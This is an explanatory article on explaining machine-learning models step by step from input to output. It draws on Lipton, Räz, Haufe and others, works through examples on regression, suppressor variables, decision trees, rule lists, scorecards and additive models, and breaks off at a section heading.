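# Mechanistic explanation of machine-learning models: input data, process and output

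## What does it mean to explain a model as input plus process equals output?

A machine-learning model is a function that uses fixed numbers, called parameters, to turn input data into an output, such as a prediction. The input may be a patient's age and blood pressure, the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. The output may be a risk score, a label or the next word. An automatic procedure called training sets the parameters by adjusting them until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. In symbols, y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, θ (theta) is the full set of parameters, f is the rule that combines x with θ, and y is the output.

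A mechanistic explanation of a model states the input, every step of the model's own process, and the output that follows. For example, a very small model might multiply a number by 2, subtract 1, replace the result with zero if it is negative, and multiply by 0.4. Its parameters are 2, 1 and 0.4. For the input 3, 2 × 3 = 6, and 6 − 1 = 5. Since 5 is not negative, it stays, and 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the output must be 2. A linear regression can be explained this way in one line, and a network with billions of parameters can in principle be explained the same way.

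This definition also applies outside machine learning. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define a model as any fixed function that produces a prediction from an input and a set of parameters. Newton's law of gravity fits this definition, with a single parameter that physicists measure. In their view, learned models differ from classical ones in little besides size.

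A mechanistic explanation needs more than a record of inputs and outputs, however long. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguishes behavioural study, which collects input-output pairs and treats the model as a black box, from mechanistic study, which examines the model's parameters and the intermediate values it computes. It makes this distinction because two models that behave identically may run very different computations, with one relying on features that hold up in new situations and the other on brittle shortcuts. For example, a table listing the right answer for every whole number from 1 to 100 gives the same outputs as the small model above on those numbers, but has no answer for 101.

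### One output, the whole model, or the training

A request for an explanation can concern a single output, the whole model, or the training that produced the model, and the answers differ, sometimes widely. As an example, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells a medical case in which a model that predicted the probability of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma.

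Suppose one of those patients asks about her score. The answer is the calculation on her own data, in which the entry for asthma lowers the score. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) uses the common term for this, local explainability. A hospital that wants to know how the model scores patients in general needs a global explanation, which would have to cover the rule and all the parameters. Patients with asthma died less often in the training data because they had received more aggressive treatment. A doctor would most want to know this, but even a complete and exact mechanistic explanation of the model would leave it out, because it is a fact about where the parameters came from. If a hospital used the model to decide who needs care first, those patients would receive less of the treatment that had kept them alive.

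*Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, by the philosopher Buijsman, also distinguishes the output, which depends on the input, from the function itself, which depends on the training data and training procedure. In his example, face recognition systems were far less accurate on darker skin because the data set contained mostly light-skinned faces, and a more representative data set narrowed the gap significantly. Examining the calculation for a single photograph could not have revealed that cause.

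Developers control training but do not know what process it produces. Barez and colleagues write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Training-data attribution, a separate group of methods, traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples and mostly leaves the internal computation unexamined. How and why training forms one process rather than another remains largely an open question. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), research on the insides of networks has mostly described what trained networks learned. Gambhir and colleagues count the training procedure as part of a model's specification, which makes sense for a physicist who wants to reproduce a result. But once training has fixed the parameters, calculating an output does not involve the training procedure, and a mechanistic explanation starts from the parameters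 as they stand.

### Lipton's test

An explanation can exist without anyone being able to use it. As a test, Lipton suggested that to fully understand a model, a person should be able to take the input data and the parameters and, within a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He called this property simulatability.

He admits that "reasonable" is subjective but says human cognition is limited enough to keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. One reader may give up after fifty multiplications and another after fifty thousand, but nobody would finish a billion.

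No type of model passes this test automatically. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to step through than a compact neural network. A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions, and each prediction follows a single path from the top to an end point. The whole tree may grow much faster than that path, so a person may easily follow one prediction in a tree that is far too large to take in as a whole. Lipton concludes that simulatability may come in two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

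He also describes decomposability, the property that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can state. A question in a decision tree might pick out "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a parameter in a linear model might express how strongly an input is associated with the outcome. The small model at the start of this section is easy to simulate but not decomposable, because its input and three parameters don't represent anything. Real models also lack decomposability when their inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered, and Lipton notes that linear models often need such inputs to perform as well as deep networks.

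A person may misinterpret even a parameter with an obvious meaning, although the arithmetic behind it is exact. In his example, the association between vaccination and the risk of flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

Lipton's remaining notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model can be proven to reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has yet seen. For deep networks, he wrote in 2016, nobody could guarantee beforehand that training would work on a new problem. A person could step through every calculation of a network without knowing whether training it again would produce the same parameters.

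### The trace

A trace is the complete list of calculations that a model performs on one input, such as the earlier four lines of arithmetic for the input 3. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that every neural network has a trace for every input. They call it the "straightforward explanation" and observe that if a network turns x into y, the trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y. But they say it is typically a poor explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

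This seems to conflict with the usual description of neural networks as black boxes. Gambhir and colleagues reconcile the two by comparing a deep network to a pseudo-random number generator. The network is typically deterministic computer code that a person could in principle inspect in full, just as one could in principle work out the generator's next number, but in practice nobody can do either. A proprietary model is different because a user without access to the function cannot see even a short trace.

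The trace describes the model at the wrong level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches the goal, and the physical implementation of the algorithm. A trace describes the implementation, and researchers already know essentially everything about that. They want to know the algorithm, in terms of the concepts the network learned in training.

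Ayonrinde and Jaburi also tie understanding to compression. An equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions and let us predict the next entry. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. But a trace does not compress anything, because it covers only one input, and changing a single pixel in a photograph produces a different trace.

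The length of the trace is only part of the problem. A look-up table, which stores an answer for each input, has about the shortest trace possible, which is to find the row and read off the value. Gambhir and colleagues use it as their example of a model that can be explained at each point but has no meaningful overall explanation.

The trace is, however, perfectly faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two grades of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also match the model's, layer by layer. A trace meets both standards by construction, but anyone who offers a shorter explanation has to show that it meets them too.

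### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

In the philosophy of biology and neuroscience, a "mechanistic" explanation requires more than a correct formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts that engage in activities, and the organisation of those parts and activities is responsible for the phenomenon. For example, according to the gas law, a balloon always expands when heated. The mechanism is that the gas molecules move faster and strike the balloon's skin with greater force.

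Philosophers call a description a phenomenal model if it gives the inputs and outputs of a mechanism and leaves out the relevant structure in between. Such a model can fit every observation. With machine learning it is easy to slip into this in two ways:

- A full explanation of a model that predicts flu from age and vaccination shows how the computer reached its number. It contains nothing about how the virus infects anyone. As Lipton notes, training rewards association, and an unobserved cause may lie behind both the input and the outcome.
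- A simple formula that someone fits to the outputs of a network is a phenomenal model of that network, even where the two agree perfectly. The steps in the formula are not the network's steps.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists relevance among its norms for explanations, which should include the factors that matter to the phenomenon and exclude the rest. A trace fails this norm because it includes every multiplication, whether or not it affected the result. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) makes a related point about neurons, the small units that make up a network. Each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but studying one alone does not show what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole network, so researchers look for larger units.

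There may be no single right choice of units. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that mechanisms nest inside one another, as ion channels do inside a firing nerve cell, and that the useful level depends on the purpose, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. If they are right, "every step of the process" refers to one level among several, elementary arithmetic, which has the advantage that nobody can dispute what the steps are.

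Buijsman objects to explaining models as mechanisms because, he argues, models are mathematical objects and mathematics has no causes. The encyclopedia says that mathematical proofs are not mechanisms, and a trace is a proof. He grants that a computer running a model goes through causal steps on a chip, but holds that the model is not the same thing as any particular chip. He replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, meaning that if the input or a parameter had been different, the output could have been different too.

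He may well be right about the metaphysics, but it changes little for the person who asks for an explanation. The same list of steps explains both the abstract model and the running program because, as he says himself, they produce the same output as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works.

### By design, post-hoc and model-specific

The field's terms are unsettled, though the distinctions behind them are clearer. Hildt remarks that none of the central terms is well defined, and papers do use them differently. Williams and colleagues treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, while Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretable" only for the structure of a model and "explainable" only for its connection to scientific knowledge.

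A model is explainable by design if it is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Linear regressions and small decision trees are the standard examples. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, and it often only approximates the model. LIME, for example, fits a simpler model around a single prediction.

Lipton sees an advantage in interpreting an opaque model after the fact, since this doesn't require sacrificing any of its predictive performance. He also warns that a method tuned to satisfy its audience may produce plausible but misleading explanations, as people do when they explain their own decisions.

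A model-specific explanation uses the structure of one kind of model and does not carry over to others. Chaddad, Peng and colleagues (2023) observe in *Survey of Explainable AI Techniques in Healthcare* that all explanations by design are model-specific, because they rely on the model's structure. For example, the coefficients of a regression have no counterpart in a decision tree.

Knowing that an explanation is model-specific does not establish whether it is exact. Class activation mapping, which highlights the regions of an image that counted towards a label, works only on convolutional networks (a type common in image recognition), and its original form requires a particular kind of layer near the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a score backwards through a network from neuron to neuron. Both methods are post-hoc and model-specific. LIME, by contrast, works on any model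 because it needs only to vary the inputs and observe the outputs.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained neural network do, fits these categories badly. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) classes it as post-hoc and model-specific. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a third category, separate from explanation by design and post-hoc explanation. They argue that post-hoc methods may produce explanations that merely happen to fit a network's behaviour, whereas mechanistic interpretability tries to recover a computation already present in the network.

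The survey classifies the work by timing, and by that measure it is right, because the work begins after training ends. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify it by aim, which does differ, though having that aim does not guarantee achieving it. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may identify one genuine pathway through a network and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Such an incomplete account is also an approximation, whichever category it falls under.

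## How does the explanation work for a linear regression?

A linear regression multiplies each input by a parameter, called a coefficient, and adds up the results together with a constant, called the intercept. Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat in euros from its floor area in square metres, its number of rooms and its distance from the city centre in kilometres:

rent = 200 + 12 × area + 50 × rooms − 30 × distance

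For a flat of 60 square metres with 2 rooms, 5 kilometres from the centre, the calculation is

200 + 12 × 60 + 50 × 2 − 30 × 5 = 200 + 720 + 100 − 150 = 870

The full trace from input to output consists of three multiplications, two additions and one subtraction, and a reader can check it by hand.

The same calculation works for every other flat. For one with 80 square metres and 3 rooms, 2 kilometres from the centre, the prediction is 200 + 960 + 150 − 60 = 1,250. The two predictions differ by 380, of which 240 is for the extra 20 square metres, 50 for the extra room and 90 for being 3 kilometres closer.

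Answering "what if" questions takes even less work. If the first flat were 8 kilometres from the centre instead of 5, its predicted rent would fall by 3 × 30 = 90, to 780, and the other terms would stay the same. The formula can also be used to find the input that gives a desired prediction. A tenant who can pay only 750 needs the predicted rent to be 120 lower, so they could look for an otherwise identical flat 4 kilometres further out.

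A coefficient is therefore the change in the output when one input rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Its size depends on the input's unit. If distance were measured in metres, its coefficient would be −0.03 instead of −30, and every prediction would stay the same. So a larger coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that an input matters more. In the first flat, area contributes 720 and rooms only 100, although the coefficient is 12 for area and 50 for rooms.

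### Least squares

The usual way to train such a model is least squares, which picks the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared errors. An error is the actual rent minus the predicted rent. For example, three flats of 40, 60 and 80 square metres might rent for 700, 900 and 1,160, with area as the only input. The formula 200 + 12 × area has errors of 20, −20 and 0, and their squares add up to 800. The formula 230 + 11.5 × area has errors of 10, −20 and 10, and their squares add up to 600, which is the lowest total possible for a straight line.

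We can calculate this line directly, without trial and error. The total squared error plotted against the parameters forms a bowl, and the slope at its lowest point is zero in every direction. Writing this condition for each parameter gives the normal equations, XᵀXβ = Xᵀy. Here X is the table of inputs, with one row per flat and a column of ones for the intercept, y is the list of actual rents, and β is the list of parameters.

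The equations have a single solution if no column of the table is an exact combination of the others. If one is, the bowl becomes a trough with a level floor, and every point on that floor fits the data equally well. *Double Descent* (Christensen, 2024) shows that the predictions for the training data are still unique in that case, even though the coefficients are not. So the unique solution that Lipton counts in favour of linear models is guaranteed only when no column can be built exactly from the others.

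### Logistic regression

A plain sum is a poor way to predict a probability, because it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Logistic regression fixes this by passing the sum, z, through an S-shaped curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718. The curve turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a model predicts the probability that a flat finds a tenant within a week, using

z = 0.5 + 0.01 × area + 0.2 × rooms − 0.3 × distance

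For the first flat, z = 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 1.5 = 0. Since e^0 = 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

The explanation is one step longer than before and just as complete, but "what if" questions become harder to answer. If the flat were a kilometre closer to the centre, z would rise to 0.3 and the probability would rise by about seven percentage points, to about 57%. For a flat of 160 square metres with 6 rooms, a kilometre from the centre, z is 3 and the probability is 95.3%. The coefficient is the same for this flat, but moving it a kilometre closer raises the probability by only about one percentage point, to 96.4%.

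The odds of finding a tenant are the probability of finding one divided by the probability of not finding one. For every flat, each kilometre closer multiplies these odds by exactly e^0.3, or about 1.35, but a reader has to think in odds to use this.

Lenders depend on models of this kind. According to Lipton, the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. The inputs include the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments.

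### Why linear models are easy to grasp

The philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, looks for the properties that make a linear model understandable. He is concerned with the function that a trained model computes, and he leaves aside whether the function is right about the world. He finds four properties:

- The function has a simple shape. With one input it is a straight line, with two a flat surface, and with more the equivalent of a flat surface in higher dimensions, which nobody can draw in full.
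- Each parameter has an intuitive meaning, namely how heavily its input counts.
- The contributions simply add up, with no interaction between inputs. An extra room adds 50 to the predicted rent whether the flat is central or remote.
- The same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so anyone who knows how the function behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them.

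Räz takes his tests for grasping a model from earlier philosophers. By these tests, people grasp a model to the extent that they can manipulate it and work out what would follow, or can roughly anticipate its behaviour without calculating. The rent formula does well on both tests. People can see from the minus sign that moving a flat outwards lowers the predicted rent.

Räz's analysis covers only models that predict a quantity. In a logistic regression, the sum z has all four properties, but the probability does not, since the effect of a kilometre on it depends on everything else about the flat. Only the direction of the effect stays the same, so being closer to the centre always raises the probability.

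### The same outputs from different coefficients

Suppose every flat in the training data has exactly one room for each 30 square metres, so that rooms = area / 30. Then 50 × rooms equals 1.67 × area, and a model can leave rooms out altogether if it puts 13.67 (more exactly, 13⅔) on area:

rent = 200 + 13.67 × area − 30 × distance

For the first flat this gives 200 + 820 − 150 = 870, as before. A model with coefficients of 17 on area and −100 on rooms gives the same result, because 1,020 − 200 is also 820. All three models make the same prediction for every flat in the data, so their errors are identical and least squares gives no reason to prefer one.

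The three models give different predictions for flats unlike those in the training data. If the owner of the 60-square-metre flat put up a wall to make a third room, the predicted rent would rise by 50 in the original model, stay the same in the model without rooms, and fall by 100 in the last. Each model's trace is an exact and true account of how that model gets to 870. But nobody could tell which of the three models was used by looking only at predictions for flats like those in the training data.

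Statistical software faces this problem routinely and settles it by convention. Christensen gives the example of a model that predicts an average for each of several groups by adding a group effect to a common term. Suppose the groups are three districts with average rents of 700, 900 and 1,100 and equal numbers of flats. Putting these numbers into his formulas gives the following coefficients:

| Convention | Common term | District A | District B | District C |
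|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common term | 0 | 700 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Common term is the overall average | 900 | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| District A is the baseline | 700 | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| District C is the baseline | 1,100 | −400 | −200 | 0 |
| Smallest squared coefficients | 675 | 25 | 225 | 425 |

Every row yields the same three predictions. The coefficient for District B can be 900, 225, 200, 0 or −200, so it explains nothing on its own. The data do determine the difference between any two districts, which is 200 or 400 depending on the pair and is the same in every row.

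The training procedure can also determine which coefficients the model gets. Gradient descent starts from a set of parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. Christensen proves that if it starts from zero and converges, it ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. For the rent model, those coefficients would be about 13.65 for area and 0.46 for rooms. A different starting point can lead to different coefficients that give the same predictions for the training data.

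Exact duplication is easy to detect. More often, the number of rooms roughly follows the area, with a few exceptions. Least squares then has a single solution, but that solution depends on the exceptions, so replacing a handful of flats can change both coefficients a lot while barely changing the predictions.

### Coefficients that change sign

Adding an input can reverse the sign of a coefficient already in the model. Lipton illustrates this with vaccination and flu but gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose 400 of 500 old people and 100 of 500 young people are vaccinated. Among the old, 25% of the vaccinated and 30% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, 5% of the vaccinated and 10% of the unvaccinated catch it.

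That makes 105 cases among the 500 vaccinated people, or 21%, and 70 among the 500 unvaccinated, or 14%. With vaccination as the only input, least squares gives

risk in % = 14 + 7 × vaccinated

where "vaccinated" is 1 for yes and 0 for no. With age as a second input, it gives

risk in % = 10 + 20 × old − 5 × vaccinated

The people and the data are the same, but the coefficient has gone from +7 to −5. Both numbers are correct. Vaccinated people in this group catch flu more often overall because most of them are old, but within each age group they catch it less often. A patient given only the first formula would have a complete explanation of her score and might well decide against the vaccine.

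Räz accepts that linear models depend heavily on the choice of inputs and calls this a real problem. He treats it as a problem with understanding something *with* a model, rather than understanding the model itself. The distinction is sound, since the first formula is clear as a formula. But most people who ask about a coefficient want to use the model to understand flu.

### Inputs unrelated to the outcome

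An input that has no statistical relation to the outcome can still have a large coefficient. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a brain recording with two channels. One picks up the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance. If the signal is 1 and the disturbance 4, the channels read 5 and 4, and 5 − 4 = 1 recovers the signal. The best model therefore has coefficients of 1 and −1. The second channel's coefficient is as large in magnitude as the first's, although the second channel alone would be useless for prediction.

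Such an input is a suppressor variable, one that improves predictions only by removing noise from another input. In another example by the same researchers, the uninformative channel's coefficient is twice the informative channel's. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer, the uninformative channel has 0.04, and their best combination has 0.92.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the general rule for two inputs of which only one is related to the outcome. If the noise in the two inputs has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the unrelated input's coefficient in the best linear model is −c × s₁/s₂ times that of the related input. The unrelated input's coefficient is zero only when the noise is uncorrelated. In one of their settings, with c = 0.8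 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is about −1.01, so the unrelated input gets slightly more weight than the related one.

They also worked out the results that popular post-hoc methods would give for this model. LIME and the usual version of SHAP, a method that divides an output among the inputs, both assign importance to the suppressor. A few methods that account for correlations in the data assign it none.

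*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may need age to adjust each reading for what is normal at that age. Age then has a nonzero coefficient, and a doctor who concludes from it that age is a risk factor is wrong. Similarly, a coefficient on sex in a hiring model doesn't show whether the model uses sex to predict performance or to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from some other input.

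Wilming and colleagues conclude that even simple models have no unambiguous interpretation without knowledge of how the data arose. This is true of what coefficients reveal about the data. A single counterexample is enough to prove it, but does not show how often suppressors cause problems in practice. The paper holds that suppressors are widespread but supports this with examples rather than counts. The researchers also do not expect every real suppressor to be completely unrelated to the outcome.

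None of this affects the trace, because the model still computes exactly 5 − 4 = 1 in the brain recording. For linear models, the 2013 paper proposes keeping the model unchanged and also reporting the covariance of each input with the model's output. This covariance is zero for the channel that contains only the heartbeat, since that channel does not vary with the signal. Someone who wants to reproduce the output needs the coefficients, but a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the covariances, because the coefficients could point to the wrong tissue.

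### Thousands of inputs

A linear model with n inputs takes n multiplications and n additions or subtractions. With 5,000 inputs, that is 10,000 operations, and a person who needed ten seconds for each would work for nearly 28 hours without a break. The model would fail Lipton's test, although it has the same form as the rent formula. Räz agrees that people may lose their overall grasp of such a model even if they understand perfectly well how linear models work. He thinks this happens gradually as the number of inputs grows, whatever the kind of model.

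With 5,000 inputs, a simple "what if" question about a linear model is still easy to answer, even when a full trace is impractical. Because the contributions add up, calculating the effect of changing one input takes a single multiplication and doesn't require looking at the other 4,999.

The individual coefficients also become less reliable as descriptions of the data. Christensen shows that the coefficients cannot be unique when the inputs outnumber the cases, as in a medical model with 20,000 gene measurements as inputs and 300 patients to learn from. A common response is to add a penalty for large coefficients to the squared error. This usually produces a single solution, but only because of the penalty. The data contain no information that favours this solution over others with the same fit.

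Some penalties set most coefficients to zero, which leaves a shorter formula that is easier to step through. Haufe and colleagues point out that these penalties don't guard against suppressors, because an input that keeps a nonzero coefficient may still be one.

### What is true of the model and what is true of the world

For a one-room flat of 20 square metres that is 20 kilometres from the centre, the rent formula gives 200 + 240 + 50 − 600 = −110 euros a month. The explanation of this result is complete and correct, even though a negative rent is unrealistic.

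Less absurd predictions have the same limitation. If the 60-square-metre flat actually rents for 930, the formula explains the predicted 870 but not the other 60. Such a remainder can be most of what people want to know. Cox (2021), in *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions*, fitted a line to a data set of family heights and found that the father's height accounts for about 7.5% of the variation in the height of adult children. Adding the mother's height raises this to 10.7%, and adding the child's sex raises it to about 64%, although all three models are equally easy to explain.

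Cox also asks what would happen to children's heights if fathers were taller, which a regression cannot answer. If tall men tended to marry tall women and only the mother's height mattered, the father's height would still predict the child's. In his data, the father's height helps predict the child's even when the mother's is known, but he stresses that "holding fixed" is a causal idea that has no counterpart in the statistics of a regression.

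In a model, it is easy to change one input and hold the others fixed, but in the world inputs often change together. When the heart beats harder during the brain recording, both channels rise and the output stays the same, whereas raising the second channel alone in the model would lower the output. Similarly, a landlord who adds a room to a flat by building an extension also adds floor area, while one who adds a room by putting up a wall does not. The coefficient of 50 is the amount the model adds to the predicted rent in the second case, though a tenant may or may not be willing to pay it.

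People who act on a correct explanation of a model can make the model less accurate. Lipton describes how borrowers can improve their debt ratio, and so their credit score, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. Their score rises, as the formula implies, but their ability to repay a loan doesn't change. If enough people do this, the score becomes a worse predictor of who will repay.

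## Which other models can be explained in full?

A person can also work through decision trees, rule lists, scoring systems and additive models from input to output, as long as they are small. Trees grow by adding branches, rule lists by adding rules, and scoring systems and additive models by adding terms.

### Decision trees

The trace of a decision tree is the path of questions and answers that leads to the output. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use a textbook example that predicts whether someone will read a message:

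- If the message is long, the person skips it.
- If it is short and starts a new thread, the person reads it.
- If it is short and continues an old thread, the person reads it if they know the author and skips it otherwise.

As a tree, this has three questions and four end points, for a total of seven nodes. For a short follow-up from a known author, the full trace is "short, follow-up, known author, so reads".

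Räz considers both trees and linear models highly interpretable, but for such different reasons that he treats them as separate paradigms. Every extra square metre changes the rent formula's prediction, whereas the prediction of a tree for rent stays the same until an input crosses a threshold, and can then change a lot.

Each extra level of a tree adds one question to a path and can double the number of paths. A full tree with six questions on every path has 64 end points and 127 nodes. With twenty questions on every path, it has over a million end points, but a single prediction still takes only twenty answers.

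### Conditions that the output does not need

The trace for the short follow-up includes a condition that doesn't affect the output. The person would have read the message even if it had started a new thread, so "short" and "known author" alone guarantee the output. Izza and colleagues call such a condition redundant.

They found redundant conditions in most of the trees they examined. One program they tested is meant to produce interpretable trees, and they limited its trees to six levels. Across thirty data sets, the share of paths with at least one redundant condition ranged from zero to 86%. On the affected paths, an average of 17% to 45% of the inputs were redundant, depending on the data set. Programs that search for the smallest accurate tree can also produce redundant conditions. In one such tree, for tic-tac-toe, a path has five conditions when two would be enough.

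For some tasks, every decision tree has a path with unnecessary conditions. Suppose an alarm should ring if any of ten sensors detects smoke. A tree has to check the sensors one after another, so if only the last one it checks detects smoke, the path consists of nine "no" answers and one "yes", even though the "yes" alone is enough to explain the alarm. Izza and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of sensors, whatever order the tree checks them in.

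Their remedy is to drop one condition at a time, putting it back if any path to a different output becomes possible. This takes a computer almost no time, but it requires the whole tree, so a reader who has only the path can't do it.

They conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if that means having short explanations. The path is still the exact trace, because the model does go through the question about the thread. A programmer checking the model needs the full path, while a doctor who wants to know which symptoms settled a diagnosis is better off with the shortened version.

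### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies determines the output. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give this one for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
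3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

For a 22-year-old with five prior offences, the first two rules don't apply and the third gives "yes". A full explanation has to include the rules that didn't apply, so it gets longer the further down the list the rule that applies is.

The rule that applied may not show what would change the prediction. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences gets "yes" from the first rule, which mentions only age and sex. At 24 he would still get "yes", from the third rule, though the first rule might lead him to expect the prediction to change.

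Any decision tree can be rewritten as a rule list, and vice versa. As a list, the full tree with 64 end points may need 63 rules and a final "otherwise". Angelino and colleagues' program keeps lists short by scoring each one on its number of errors plus a penalty for each rule. It also proves that no other list made from the same candidate rules has a lower total. With a smaller penalty, the best list can be longer.

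### Scoring systems and credit scorecards

A scoring system is a linear model whose coefficients are small whole numbers, which people can add up in their heads. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, give the example of CHADS₂, a score for the risk of stroke. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A table converts the total into a risk:

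| Points | Risk of stroke |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 18.2% |

An 80-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points and a risk of 8.5%.

A panel of experts chose the inputs and points for CHADS₂. Ustun and Rudin's method learns a score's inputs and points from data, and it penalises each additional input. They warn that the common shortcut of training an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its coefficients can produce predicted risks that don't match the observed ones.

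Credit scorecards divide each input into intervals, called bins, and assign points to each bin. According to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), the points are the coefficients of a logistic regression, usually rescaled so that a chosen number of points doubles the odds. If 20 points double the odds, a coefficient of 0.7 becomes 0.7 × 20 / 0.693, or about 20 points, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, shows part of a scorecard:

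| Monthly income | Points | Payments 30 to 59 days late | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 2 | None | 8 |
| Up to 3,000 | −4 | One | −13 |
| 3,000 to 5,000 | −3 | Two or more | −29 |
| 5,000 to 7,000 | 0 | | |
| 7,000 to 10,000 | 3 | | |
| Over 10,000 | 5 | | |

An applicant with an income of 4,000 and one late payment gets −3 − 13 = −16 points from these two inputs. Without the late payment, the total would be −3 + 8 = 5. Anyone can also see that an applicant whose income is missing gets more points than one who earns 6,000, and can ask the lender why.

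The card grows with the number of bins, but computing a score takes only one look-up and one addition per input. The card doesn't show why a bin ends at 5,000. An automatic procedure or an expert may have set that boundary, which is one reason Poretschkin argues for examining the workflow as well as the finished model.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model has a curve for each input where a linear model has a coefficient. Some versions also have terms for a few pairs of inputs:

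g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted output, β₀ is a constant, fⱼ is the curve for input j, and fᵢⱼ is the extra contribution of inputs i and j together. The function g depends on the kind of output. For a quantity such as rent, g leaves the value unchanged. For a probability, g is the logarithm of the odds, so the last step in computing the prediction applies the S-shaped curve from logistic regression. If every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms, the model is an ordinary linear or logistic regression.

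In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained such a model to predict the probability of death from pneumonia. Its constant is about −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. For a patient with both, if the other terms sum to zero, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or about 30%.

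The contributions add up as in a linear model, but the effect of a given change in an input depends on the input's starting value. The curve for age is flat from 18 to 50 and rises by 0.35 between 70 and 86. A reader therefore has to look at the whole curve. For a pair of inputs, the reader needs a heat map, a grid whose colours show the contribution of each combination of values.

Explainable boosting machines are a widely used version. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes how training builds up the curves:

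1. Take one input and fit a small decision tree, using only that input, to the errors that the model still makes.
2. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve and recalculate the errors.
3. Do the same for the next input, and keep going round all the inputs.

Suppose flats over 70 square metres rent for 100 euros more than the model currently predicts, and smaller ones for 100 euros less. If the fraction is 0.01, this step raises the curve by 1 euro above 70 square metres and lowers it by 1 euro below. Because the steps are small, the order of the inputs hardly matters. After fitting the curves for single inputs, the program ranks all pairs of inputs by how well they account for the remaining errors and adds the best few to the model.

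In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) recommend 5,000 rounds for the best results. With 46 inputs, that makes 230,000 small trees, and the program also repeats the training on resampled data and averages the results. Nobody has to read these trees, because all the trees for one input combine into a single curve made of flat steps (*Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, 2023). To make a prediction, the model looks up one value per term and adds the values together.

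### The pneumonia model

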